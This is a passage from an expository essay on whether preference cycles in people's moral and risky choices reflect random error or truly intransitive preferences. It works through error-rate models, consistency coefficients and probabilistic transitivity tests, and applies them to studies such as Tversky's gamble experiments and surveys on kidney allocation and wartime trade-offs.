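*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*) × [(1 − *e*) + *e*] = *e*(1 − *e*).

For an error rate *e*, the reversal rate is 2*e*(1 − *e*), exactly twice the rate of cycles. An error rate of 10% gives a reversal rate of 18% and cycles in 9% of triads. An error rate of 14% gives 24% and 12%, and guessing, which is an error rate of 50%, gives 50% and 25%.

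In five of the seven rows with a mistake, the answers still fit a ranking, but the wrong one. So a respondent without cycles may still have made several mistakes.

The halving rule also works when some people make more mistakes than others, because it holds for each person and so for the average. On the hardest pairs in the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, the reversal rate was about 20%, so the rule predicts cycles in 10% of triads. Calculating from the average error rate of 14% instead would give 12%, which is too high because some respondents made far fewer errors than others.

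### When distant options are easier to compare

The calculation so far treats mistakes as slips. If most of them are close calls instead, the error rate should fall as the options get further apart. With a separate error rate for each pair, the probability of a cycle is

(1 − *e*<sub>AB</sub>)(1 − *e*<sub>BC</sub>)*e*<sub>AC</sub> + *e*<sub>AB</sub>*e*<sub>BC</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>AC</sub>).

The Bradley-Terry model shows how much this matters. Suppose A leads B by 1.8 points and B leads C by 1.8 points, so that the respondent makes a mistake on each of these pairs 14% of the time. A then leads C by 3.6 points, and the error rate on that pair is only 2.6%. The probability of a cycle is

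0.86 × 0.86 × 0.026 + 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.974 = 0.038.

Cycles appear in 3.8% of triads, less than a third of the 12% that a constant error rate of 14% would produce.

To predict cycles, a researcher has to measure the reversal rate of every pair separately and record which option the person usually chooses. The average reversal rate isn't enough, because two respondents with the same average can produce cycles at different rates. In this example, reversal rates of 24%, 24% and 5% average 18% and produce cycles in 3.8% of triads. A respondent with a constant error rate of 10% has the same average reversal rate but produces cycles in 9% of triads.

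Noise can also produce more cycles than the halving rule predicts. Suppose A resembles B and B resembles C, which makes those comparisons easy, but A and C have so little in common that the respondent can only guess between them. If the respondent never makes a mistake on the easy pairs, half of all passes through the triad will produce a cycle, twice the rate for someone who guesses on all three pairs.

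People may produce cycles when judging crimes because they lack a complete ranking, even if they have no circular preferences. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, had 80 students judge every pair of ten offences. The pooled answers fitted a scale of seriousness very well, but many students divided the offences into groups that they could not compare with one another. Someone who firmly ranks two offences but guesses when comparing either with a third will produce a cycle among the three 25% of the time, the same as if they had guessed on all three pairs.

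### Seven options and the coefficient of consistency

Seven moral principles form 35 triads. On average, a respondent who guesses will produce 8.75 cycles, and one with a constant error rate of 14% will produce 4.2. At most 14 triads can be cyclic at once, because triads share pairs.

The usual way to summarise such a result is the coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use it to judge whether a set of pairwise choices can support a ranking, and give the formulas. For *n* options and *T* cyclic triads, the coefficient is

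ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*<sub>max</sub>,

where *T*<sub>max</sub> is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if *n* is even. A coefficient of 1 means that there are no cycles, and 0 means that there are as many as possible. With seven options and 4.2 cycles, it is 1 − 4.2/14, or 0.70.

The number of comparisons each option wins is enough to calculate *T*. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option that wins *s* comparisons therefore beats both of the others in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triads, and adding these numbers over all the options gives the number of triads without a cycle. If the seven principles win 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the total is 35. Seven principles form 35 triads, so there are no cycles.

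Now suppose that the respondent makes one mistake and chooses the bottom principle over the top one. The wins become 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the total falls to 30. There are now five cycles, and the coefficient drops from 1 to 0.64. If the respondent had instead chosen the lower of two neighbouring principles, those two would have swapped places in the ranking, leaving no cycles and a coefficient of 1. The coefficient therefore depends on where the mistakes fall as well as how many there are.

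| How the respondent makes mistakes | Average cycles | Coefficient | All 21 choices correct | No cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every pair | 0.35 | 0.98 | 81% | 86% |
| 10% on every pair | 3.15 | 0.78 | 11% | 22% |
| 14% on every pair | 4.2 | 0.70 | 4% | 12% |
| Guesses on every pair | 8.75 | 0.38 | Almost never | 0.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, 14% on neighbouring pairs | 0.26 | 0.98 | 35% | At least 74% |

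The last row assumes the seven principles are equally far apart. The respondent in that row makes as many mistakes on neighbouring principles as the respondent with a constant 14% error rate, but produces only a sixteenth as many cycles.

Anyone comparing coefficients needs to know how many options each survey had. Guessing gives an average coefficient of 0.75 with three options, 0.38 with seven and 0.15 with 19. Pokharel and colleagues show that the coefficient falls towards a fixed limit as options are added if the share of cyclic triads stays the same. A respondent with a constant error rate of 14% would have a coefficient of 0.70 for seven principles but 0.59 for Thurstone's 19 offences. Statistical software from the University of Tübingen helps by reporting the number of cycles expected from random choices along with the observed number and the maximum.

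A coefficient from one pass is also imprecise. At a constant error rate of 14%, the number of cycles among seven options has a standard deviation of 2.8, which gives the coefficient a standard deviation of about 0.20. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) gives a way to calculate confidence intervals when the choice probabilities differ between pairs. But the intervals are guaranteed to be accurate only as the number of options becomes large, so they may be inaccurate for seven.

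Counting cycles can also miss real circular preferences. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found in simulations that Kendall and Babington Smith's test, which checks three options at a time, had limited power to detect choices that no single scale could explain. A method that combined all the comparisons did substantially better.

### Why "no cycles at all" is too strict

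Requiring respondents to have no cycles would disqualify nearly four in five people who have a transitive ranking of seven items but a 10% chance of error on each pair. Their chance of getting all 21 choices right is 0.9²¹, or 11%. Some combinations of errors produce a different ranking that also has no cycles, so the total chance of having no cycles, summed over all 5,040 possible rankings, is 22%.

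Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues faced the same problem with a different measure of consistency in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022). They asked 1,745 people how to end a war in which sacrificing civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. Each person answered 21 versions of the dilemma with different numbers of lives at stake, then another 21 in which one side had supported the war or volunteered to fight. The researchers counted violations of a standard rule of rational choice, which forbids a set of choices from implying both that one outcome is more right than another and that it isn't.

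Guzmán and colleagues simulated the effect of a single mistake by taking respondents with perfect records, meaning no violations, and changing one of each person's 21 answers at random. In the version where neither side had wanted the war, only 39% of these simulated respondents still had perfect records. They therefore consider zero violations too strict a standard for people.

The real respondents did better than the simulated ones, with 71% free of violations. Some were certain to pass because they always protected every civilian or always saved as many soldiers as possible. But even among people who sometimes chose a compromise, 59% had no violations. This suggests that people made very few serious mistakes, though not necessarily fewer than one each. A real mistake is probably close to the intended answer, so it can cause fewer violations than a random change, which can produce any answer.

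### How often cycles appear in surveys

A survey of university students' motivation found fewer cycles than a constant error rate of 10% would produce. Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021), in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, asked the students what drove them to study. Three of the nine statements were about interest in learning, three were about outside rewards such as a diploma, and three were about social life. Students compared each statement with the six from the other two groups, which gave 27 pairs and 27 triads.

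In the first study, 250 students had to choose one statement from each pair, and on average 5% of the triads were cyclic. In the second, 94 other students could also answer "Equally important". Their average violation rate was 4%, and 55 of them had no violations.

The drop from 5% to 4% is small, but ties also change what counts as a violation. With three possible answers to each question, a triad has 27 patterns, of which 13 fit a ranking with ties and 14 do not. A student who guessed would violate a ranking in 52% of triads, compared with 25% under forced choice. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) reports that ties also raise the maximum number of inconsistent triads, from two to four in a survey of four options. The ordinary coefficient of consistency is therefore the wrong measure for surveys that allow "equal" answers.

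The students' rates are close to those for judgments of physical facts. Tyumeneva and Vergeles cite an earlier study by Morris and colleagues in which people ordered others by qualities such as height and weight, and 4% of comparisons broke transitivity. Heights can't form a cycle, so intransitive judgments of height must contain errors.

Without repeated questions, we can't tell whether noise explains the cycles, but a small amount would be enough. A constant error rate of 5.3% would produce cycles in 5% of triads. So would a Bradley-Terry model with an error rate of 16% on the two closer pairs in each triad and under 4% on the third. These models imply very different levels of reliability among the students, and we can't distinguish them by the cycle rate alone.

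Tyumeneva and Vergeles argue that the cycles were not purely random, because about 60% of students had none and random answers would have produced cycles in a quarter of triads. But that rate applies only if students guessed every answer, and random mistakes can be much less frequent. Each pair also belonged to three triads, so one mistake could create three cycles, and about 60% of the students with any cycles had one to three.

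If every student ranked the three kinds of motive in blocks, for example all three interests above all three rewards, and made mistakes 5.3% of the time, about 57% would have no cycles. That is close to the 61% (152 of 250) who actually had none. The expected share would be lower if students mixed the three kinds in their rankings. A few students were clearly less reliable, since the highest individual rate was 44%, but ordinary mistakes could explain most of the clustering.

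*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey with an almost ideal design for measuring cycles in moral choices. The survey described eight kidney patients by age, drinking habits and whether they had had skin cancer, and 289 people judged all 28 pairs. The eight patients form 56 triads. At most 20 of these can be cyclic, and random guessing would make 14 cyclic on average. The paper used the answers to estimate how much weight to give each patient and did not look for cycles, but its Bradley-Terry scores can be used to predict how many noise would produce. If every respondent chose with the probabilities that the scores imply, about 3.8 triads per person, or 7%, would be cyclic.

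That prediction is probably too high because the scores pool everyone's answers, so disagreement between people counts as noise, as it does in Kingsley's estimates for the Colorado students.

### Are apparent moral cycles just errors?

The economist Robin Hanson's essay *Intransitivity Is Invisible* uses the same reasoning to reject the philosopher Larry Temkin's argument that moral intuitions are often intransitive, which would force people to give up either transitivity or some strong intuitions. As a comparison, Hanson imagines people watching clouds. If one watcher in a million wrongly reports an alien spaceship and one in a billion really sees one, nobody could learn about real spaceships from the reports without an enormous amount of data.

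Moral intuitions are very noisy, since they vary with the person, the culture, the moment and the wording of the question. This noise would produce about as many preference cycles as people show even if moral truth were transitive, so the cycles are little evidence against transitivity. Since most intuitions are transitive, Hanson treats any particular cycle as a mistake.

Hanson later added a testable version. Researchers would choose three options at random, such as charities, foods or films, then ask people to compare each pair and estimate the chance that they had ranked it wrongly. Hanson predicted that these estimates, once corrected for overconfidence, would account for most of the cycles. Peterson and Brown found support for transitivity in an experiment with goods and sums of money. That result is consistent with the prediction, but they did not ask people to estimate their own chance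 of error.

The argument's strength depends on how noisy the choices are. Suppose one in 100 of a respondent's triads is truly circular, meaning that if they made no mistakes they would always choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The table gives the probability that an observed cycle comes from a truly circular triad, assuming the same error rate on every pair.

| Error rate | Cycle seen once | Same cycle in two passes | Same cycle in three passes |
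|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 14% | 5% | 27% | 70% |

Hanson is right about close choices seen only once, because at least nine out of ten apparent cycles would be mistakes. For choices as lopsided as the easy kidney pairs, a single apparent cycle is as likely to be real as not. Repeating the questions reveals circular preferences even when the choices are close. Hanson allows that rare events are hard to detect without enough data, but three passes through the questions are far less data than the cloud comparison suggests is needed.

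The assumption that one triad in 100 is truly circular also matters. It may be reasonable for options chosen at random, but Temkin discussed cases that philosophers had selected because they seemed intransitive. People's consistency about random charities or films is weak evidence of how often those cases are circular. If ten triads in 100 were truly circular, a cycle seen once at an error rate of 10% would be real 47% of the time.

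In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments* (2018), Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace found moral preference cycles that random error does not explain. They asked 82 people in London which of two groups the National Health Service should treat. Option A cured 48 people whose well-being was 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect health, and option B cured 27 people whose well-being was 0.91. Options C, D and E each cured a smaller group in worse health than the option before. Participants judged each pair of options three times.

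The researchers expected many people to use a shortcut. When two groups differed only slightly in health, people would ignore that difference and save the larger group. When the difference was obvious, they would help the group that was worse off. Someone who follows this rule can choose A over B and B over C, then choose C over A.

After excluding three people who failed a basic attention test, Voorhoeve and colleagues found that 59.5% had no cycles, 35.4% had cycles in the direction the shortcut predicts, and 5.1% had other cycles. Noise alone could have produced this many people with cycles. If each choice had an 18% error rate and the researchers took each person's majority answer out of three, about 60% of people would have no cycles. But 28 people had cycles in the predicted direction and only four had others, and random mistakes would not normally favour one direction so strongly.

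Voorhoeve and colleagues reason that random mistakes are equally likely to produce either kind of cycle. This is exactly true in the Bradley-Terry model, but not with a constant error rate. At an error rate of 10%, someone whose true ranking is A, B, C will produce the predicted cycle nine times as often as its opposite. A sample made up mostly of such people could therefore show the same lopsided pattern from errors alone.

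In the actual sample, however, the choices of 35% of people best fitted a rule of always helping the worse-off group, compared with 13% for always saving the larger number. People who follow the first rule rank the options C, B, A, so their mistakes would mostly produce cycles in the opposite direction to the predicted ones. Random error would therefore have made the predicted cycles less common than the others.

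The result is evidence that not all cycles are noise, but it is compatible with much of Hanson's conclusion. Voorhoeve and colleagues think the shortcut makes these judgements untrustworthy, because it leads to choices that conflict with every standard theory of justice. If they are right, the cycles are systematic errors that repetition does not remove. The experiment also used options designed to trigger the shortcut, so it doesn't show how often such cycles arise in ordinary moral surveys.

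### What breaks the calculation

All these predictions assume that mistakes are independent. If a respondent misreads the description of A and judges A by that misreading throughout, they may get both of A's comparisons wrong. A then moves to the wrong place in the ranking, but no cycle appears. Shared mistakes like this make people look more consistent than they are.

Always clicking the same position can have the same effect. For half of the respondents in the survey by Freedman and colleagues, the patient with the lower identification number always appeared on top. Anyone in this half who always clicked the top patient would have produced a perfect ranking and a coefficient of 1. If the layout had put A above B, B above C and C above A, the same habit would always have produced a cycle. Randomising the positions separately for each pair makes the habit equivalent to random guessing, which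 the formulas account for.

Memory can distort both the observed number of cycles and the number predicted from noise. Respondents who remember choosing A over B and B over C may choose A over C to be consistent, which removes cycles their first reactions would have produced. Respondents who remember their answer to a repeated pair will also reverse it less often, which makes the estimated error rate too low and the predicted number of cycles too small. A survey with many memorable options could therefore show fewer cycles than predicted, more than predicted, or about the predicted number because the two effects cancel out.

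The effect of changing views on cycles depends on when the views change. If someone ranks the options one way on Monday and another way on Thursday, but keeps to a single ranking each day, they will reverse some choices without ever producing a cycle. Using half the reversal rate as their error rate would then predict too many cycles. If their ranking changes from one question to the next, the prediction can be too low. Someone who is equally likely to follow the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B at each choice will produce cycles a third of the time, more often than someone who guesses. To keep slow changes of mind out of the prediction, researchers should estimate the error rate from pairs repeated within the same session.

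## Testing whether a person's moral choices fit a ranking

When a person answers each pair many times, a single mistake doesn't decide the result. Researchers can estimate how often the person chooses each option and test whether a ranking could produce those proportions. The main study to do this with moral choices tested 28 people, and all 28 gave answers compatible with transitive preferences. This is evidence against strong, steady cycles in their preferences, but people who guess or whose cycles are weaker or changing can also pass these tests.

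### A fixed ranking or a changing one

There are separate tests for two possible explanations of why a person's answers vary. The person may have one fixed ranking and sometimes choose against it by mistake, or their ranking may change from one occasion to the next, while every choice follows the ranking they hold at that moment.

With a fixed ranking, the higher-ranked option should win at least half the time in every pair, provided that mistakes are less common than correct choices. Researchers call this condition weak stochastic transitivity, or the weak utility model. Write *p*(*x*, *y*) for the probability that a person chooses *x* over *y*. Cavagnaro, Yang and Regenwetter (2024), in *Choose for others as you would choose for yourself?*, a study of gambles, state the condition for any three options:

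if *p*(*x*, *y*) ≥ ½ and *p*(*y*, *z*) ≥ ½, then *p*(*x*, *z*) ≥ ½.

This test allows a lot of error, since a person can pass by choosing the preferred option in each pair 51% of the time. Cavagnaro and colleagues therefore also use a strict version, which requires choosing the preferred option at least 90% of the time in every pair.

The random utility model describes a person whose ranking changes but who makes no mistakes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate it with the adviser from the first section, who chooses repeatedly between meeting places. The adviser always picks the place nearest to that day's classroom, and teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. Overall, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre,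 each two thirds of the time. The student suspects circular preferences, but the adviser has a ranking every day, because distances cannot form a cycle.

Changing rankings still limit the proportions a person can produce. For any three options, the probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality:

*p*(*x*, *y*) + *p*(*y*, *z*) − *p*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose a ranking gets one point if it puts *x* above *y*, gets one point if it puts *y* above *z*, and loses one point if it puts *x* above *z*. A ranking that earns both points must put *x* above *z*, so it loses one. No ranking can score more than 1, and neither can an average over many rankings. The reverse also holds for up to five options, so if forced choices satisfy every triangle inequality, some mixture of rankings could have produced them. With six or more options, as with the seven moral principles discussed earlier,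 the probabilities must meet further conditions.

Either test can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose a person always chooses *x* over *y*, always chooses *y* over *z*, and chooses *x* over *z* half the time, so that the probabilities are (1, 1, 0.5). The ranking *x*, *y*, *z* satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because the higher option wins each pair at least half the time. But the sum in the triangle inequality is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Someone who ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* on every occasion would have to choose *x* over *z* every time. (Read literally, the formula for weak stochastic transitivity treats an exact 50% as a preference in both directions, which would make this example fail. Changing 0.5 to 0.51 avoids the problem, and the sum is still 1.49.)

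With probabilities (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), the person usually chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, so weak stochastic transitivity fails. The sum is only 0.8, so the random utility model holds. These are the numbers of Eve, the invented respondent whose leanings form a cycle. She could still have a ranking at every moment. Her proportions would result if she divided four fifths of the time equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the remaining fifth equally among their reverses.

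| Respondent | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strict variant | Random utility model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely wavers | 95% | 95% | 95% | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Cara | 60% | 60% | 60% | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Eve | 60% | 60% | 40% | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Undecided on one pair | 100% | 100% | 50% | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Ann | 100% | 100% | 0% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
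| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | Holds | Fails | Holds |

Only Ann, who gives the same cycle every time, fails all three tests. The respondent who guesses passes two of them, however many options the survey has, because guessing fits the random utility model as a mixture in which every ranking is equally common. A person whose answers are "consistent with transitivity" therefore may not have a stable moral view, or any view.

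A pass is stronger evidence of a ranking when there are more options, because a smaller share of the possible combinations of probabilities would pass. If all combinations for three options were equally likely, three quarters would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, two thirds would satisfy the random utility model, and 0.6% would satisfy the strict variant. For five options, about 12% would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and about 5% would satisfy the random utility model.

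### The dispute over Tversky's cycles

The best-known evidence that individuals have circular preferences comes from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He used five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. He screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to cycles, and showed them each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times. For some people, the gambles they chose most often in each pair formed a cycle, and Tversky concluded that individuals' preferences could be intransitive.

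Regenwetter and colleagues object that a cycle in one person's majority choices may be a case of Condorcet's paradox, with the person's rankings on different occasions taking the place of different voters' rankings. A cycle can also arise by chance, because with 20 answers per pair, a proportion can easily land on the wrong side of a half. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

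The 2011 paper tested the same data against the triangle inequalities. Six of the eight people had proportions that broke at least one inequality, but only one person broke them by more than chance could plausibly explain. The team then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles and again showing each pair 20 times. Of the 54 resulting sets of answers, only two, both from the same student, departed significantly from the random utility model. In 23 of the 54, the observed proportions satisfied every inequality without any allowance for chance.

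To check whether the test could have missed real violations, the researchers simulated 1,000 people with randomly chosen probabilities that violated the model. The test detected 76.6% of them. That is a respectable rate, but random violations include many large ones, so a slight cycle would be harder to detect.

The students' answers also show why counting cycles one pass at a time can mislead. Twenty passes through five gambles contain 200 triads, and random guessing would produce about 50 cycles. One student produced 49 cycles in a set of answers that satisfied every triangle inequality, while the student who significantly violated the model produced only 29 in one of the two sets.

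### Birnbaum's objection

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who studies risky choice, argues that both tests can mislead because they use only how often the person chose each option in a pair and ignore which answers the person gave together.

Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser, who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. The triangle sum (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7) is 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings fits. They say this is the only adviser whose rationality is open to question. Birnbaum (2021) disagrees. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* derives the same proportions from someone who has a single ranking, A, B, C, and makes mistakes on 10% of choices in the first two pairs and 30% in the third.

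Birnbaum's example is mathematically correct but somewhat unusual, because it requires A and C, the options furthest apart in the ranking, to be the hardest to compare. That can happen with moral options, for example when two offences have little in common. A researcher who finds a violation of the triangle inequality should therefore check the error rates before concluding that a preference is circular.

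Choices based on truly cyclic preferences can also pass both tests. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) describes a hypothetical group with equal numbers of people who have a cycle in one direction, people who have the opposite cycle, and people who have an ordinary ranking. Two thirds of the group's choices favour A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds A over C. The pooled proportions satisfy both tests even though most of the group is intransitive, because the opposite cycles largely cancel out. The same can happen when one person's preferences change between sessions.

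Birnbaum's solution, the true-and-error model, estimates error rates from repeated pairs. The respondent answers each pair twice in a session, mixed in with other questions. The model assumes that true preferences stay the same within a session, so two different answers to the same pair mean that one was a mistake. The earlier formula, 2*e*(1 − *e*), then links the reversal rate to the error rate. Each pair has its own error rate, so easy and hard choices need not be equally noisy.

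The next step is to look at all three answers in a triad together. Suppose the respondent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and later in the session gives the same three answers again. A person whose true ranking is A, B, C can do this only by making the same mistake about A and C twice. The probability is

(1 − *e*<sub>AB</sub>)² × (1 − *e*<sub>BC</sub>)² × *e*<sub>AC</sub>².

A person who truly has the cycle must avoid mistakes on all six choices, which has probability

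(1 − *e*<sub>AB</sub>)² × (1 − *e*<sub>BC</sub>)² × (1 − *e*<sub>AC</sub>)².

If each error rate is 10%, these probabilities are 0.7% and 53%. The full model repeats this calculation for all eight possible true patterns and all 64 combinations of first and second answers. It then finds the mixture of true patterns and the three error rates that best fit the data.

The table shows what this adds by comparing three invented respondents who each answer the triad twice per session over many sessions. The first always has the ranking A, B, C but makes mistakes a third of the time. The second makes no mistakes but has the ranking A, B, C in two thirds of sessions and the reverse in the rest. The third also makes no mistakes but has the ranking A, B, C in a third of sessions and each of two opposite cycles in another third.

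| | One ranking, with mistakes | Two opposite rankings | Mostly real cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 67% each | 67% each | 67% each |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Random utility model | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Reversals within a session | 44% | None | None |
| Same cycle twice in a session | 3% of sessions | Never | 67% of sessions |

A test that uses only the first row of the table cannot tell these people apart, however many answers it has, but the last two rows separate them easily.

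Birnbaum applied the model to an experiment by Butler and Pogrebna and found convincing evidence of cycles in three of 11 sets of gambles. The 100 participants had answered each set twice. In one set, the first gamble offered equal chances of £15, £15 or £3, the second a certain £10, and the third equal chances of £27, £5 or £5. Twenty-six people gave the same cycle both times. If everyone had a ranking and made mistakes on 20% of choices, only about two people in 100 would repeat a cycle.

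Birnbaum estimated that about half the participants truly had this cycle, but that figure is less certain than the raw count. The model fitted this set of gambles poorly, and participants had ranked the gambles between the two rounds, which could have changed their preferences. The cycle also ran in the opposite direction from the one Butler and Pogrebna's theory predicted.

Birnbaum's 2021 experiment followed up with 22 people, who saw each pair twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cycles at least some of the time, and 14 showed signs that their true preferences had changed. *Risky decision making* used other gambles to test for cycles that another theory predicted, and the same kind of analysis found very few people with true cycles, if any. True cycles in choices between gambles therefore seem to depend heavily on which gambles the researcher picks.

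A weakness of the true-and-error model is its assumption that preferences don't change within a session. If a person's ranking changes from one question to the next, the model counts the change as error. If they remember an answer and repeat it, a cycle caused by one mistake can appear twice and look real. In *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, Birnbaum and Quan simulated data from 57 models, including some that broke the method's assumptions, and found the analysis robust to certain violations. But simulations can't show how well people remember a moral dilemma, and a vivid story may be easier to recognise than a pair of gambles.

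### The moral choices of 28 people

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), by a team that includes Regenwetter, applies probabilistic tests to moral preferences. It reports that all 28 participants gave answers consistent with both weak stochastic transitivity and the random utility model. A variant that allowed only low error rates performed poorly. A Bayesian comparison of the models favoured varying rankings over a single ranking with errors.

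The researchers conclude that there is "some order underlying the apparent chaos" of moral disagreement. They advise policymakers to deal with extreme differences between people and each person's own uncertainty, rather than assume that many people disregard moral principles.

The failure of the strict variant is consistent with the evidence on repeated choices. On the hard kidney pairs in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time on average. A person fails a strict test of the kind defined above if even one pair falls below 90%, however consistent they are on the others. A person with a fixed ranking can still fail, as would the Bradley-Terry respondent described earlier, who made mistakes on 14% of choices between neighbouring principles.

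Gambles can produce steadier answers. In the experiment by Cavagnaro and colleagues, the 90% standard was the best of three error limits for six of the 20 students when they chose for themselves. Many students' choices fitted a simple rule, such as always taking the larger prize or always taking the better odds. A respondent who weighs several moral considerations has no equally simple rule to follow.

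The result favouring varying rankings is harder to interpret. A Bradley-Terry model derives its probabilities from fixed scores, and those probabilities always satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the random utility model. If both fit equally well, a Bayesian comparison favours the one that allows fewer possible results. With five options, the random utility model allows about 5% of all combinations of probabilities and weak stochastic transitivity about 12%. A person whose answers fall well within what both models allow would therefore give the random utility model an advantage of about 2.3 to 1, even if their moral ranking never changed.

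This advantage does not decide every comparison. Cavagnaro and colleagues used similar methods to study 20 students choosing between gambles. When the students chose for themselves, 14 were classified as having a fixed ranking with errors and four as having a varying ranking. The other two did not support transitivity. When the same students chose for a stranger, the split was nine to nine. The method can thus favour a fixed ranking with errors when people are consistent enough, because it also includes the stricter error limits. The moral result is good evidence that people's answers varied a lot, but it is much less certain whether the ranking itself changed or people wavered over close calls.

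### What 28 passes rule out

Even a perfect test could miss a minority with real cycles. If 10% of a population had them, a random sample of 28 people would include none of that minority about 5% of the time. The result therefore makes it unlikely that detectable circular moral preferences are common, but it cannot show that they are absent.

A real test is not perfect, and its power depends on how steadily a person follows the cycle and how often each pair returns. Suppose a person truly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but makes mistakes at rate *e* on each pair. The triangle sum is

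(1 − *e*) + (1 − *e*) − *e* = 2 − 3*e*.

If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but gives the opposite answer with probability *e* each time, then P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) equals 2 − 3*e*. A random utility model requires this sum to be at most 1, and it exceeds 1 only if *e* is below a third. If *e* is between a third and a half, the person's choices fit the model despite the cycle, and more repetitions won't reveal it by that test. The choices would still violate weak stochastic transitivity, but the proportions would be so close to a half that a researcher would need a great many answers to be sure.

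The next table gives the chance of detecting such a cycle in a single triad, using a test for a violation of the triangle inequality in one direction. The test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

| Error rate on each pair | 6 answers per pair | 10 answers per pair | 20 answers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 14% | 53% | 76% | 96% |
| 25% | 14% | 20% | 33% |
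| A third or more | At most 5% | At most 5% | At most 5% |

At a 14% error rate, which is typical of the hard kidney pairs, six answers per pair would reveal the cycle only about half the time. If 19% of people had such a cycle, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that everyone in a sample of 28 would pass. With 20 answers per pair, the share of people that gives the same chance falls to about 11%. A joint test of many triads would have different figures, but it would also have trouble detecting cycles that people follow loosely.

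Birnbaum's example shows that more answers would not help with a person who has one cycle in some sessions and the opposite cycle in others. Changing the story each time a pair returns makes the pair harder to remember, but it could create a similar problem. If someone chooses loyalty over fairness in a story about colleagues and fairness over loyalty in a story about voting, the combined proportion describes neither judgement. Combining answers across stories could also cancel out opposite cycles, or produce a cycle from different transitive rankings.

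A better moral survey would show all three pairs of a triad twice in every session and record the order of the answers. The researcher could then apply both the proportion tests and the true-and-error model to the same person's answers.

### Consistency in trade-offs between civilians and soldiers

Guzmán and colleagues tested moral consistency by looking for contradictions in people's answers to the wartime dilemmas described in the previous section, rather than by repeating pairs.

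Suppose that in one version a person can spare 2 million civilians and save no soldiers, spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, or spare no civilians and save 7 million soldiers. They choose the first option. In another version, the first option is the same, but sparing 1 million civilians now saves only 2 million soldiers, and sparing none saves 4 million. This time they choose the middle option. Their first choice implies that sparing 2 million civilians is at least as right as sparing 1 million and saving 3 million soldiers. Their second implies that sparing 1 million civilians and saving 2 million soldiers is at least as right as sparing 2 million civilians. Together, the choices rank saving 2 million soldiers at least as high as saving 3 million, even though the same number of civilians are spared, so they conflict.

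Over 21 versions, a person could commit up to 152 violations of this kind. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61. Simulated people who responded to the numbers as real people did on average, but whose answers to different versions were otherwise unrelated, had a median of 45. Real respondents had a median of zero, and 94% of them had seven or fewer. It is therefore very hard to be this consistent by luck, or merely by being more willing to sacrifice civilians when doing so saves more soldiers.

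The experiment also distinguishes people who change their ranking from people who contradict themselves. Of all respondents, 78% changed at least some of their judgements between the 21 versions in which neither side had wanted the war and the 21 in which one side had supported it or volunteered. In a model of the average answers, where a weight of 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally, the weight on civilian lives was 0.61 when neither side was willing, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Among the people who changed their judgements, 49% had no violations in either set of 21, and 86% had seven or fewer in both. Many of them followed different rankings in different circumstances, and pooling their answers would have made them look inconsistent.

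This is some of the best evidence that people can make orderly moral trade-offs, but it covers a narrow kind of choice. Every version asked respondents to weigh the same two quantities, so anyone who valued a civilian at a fixed number of soldiers would automatically be consistent. Cycles are more likely when different pairs draw attention to different considerations, as with the health service patients in the experiment by Voorhoeve and colleagues. A respondent could be consistent about civilians and soldiers and still have a cycle among loyalty, fairness and care.

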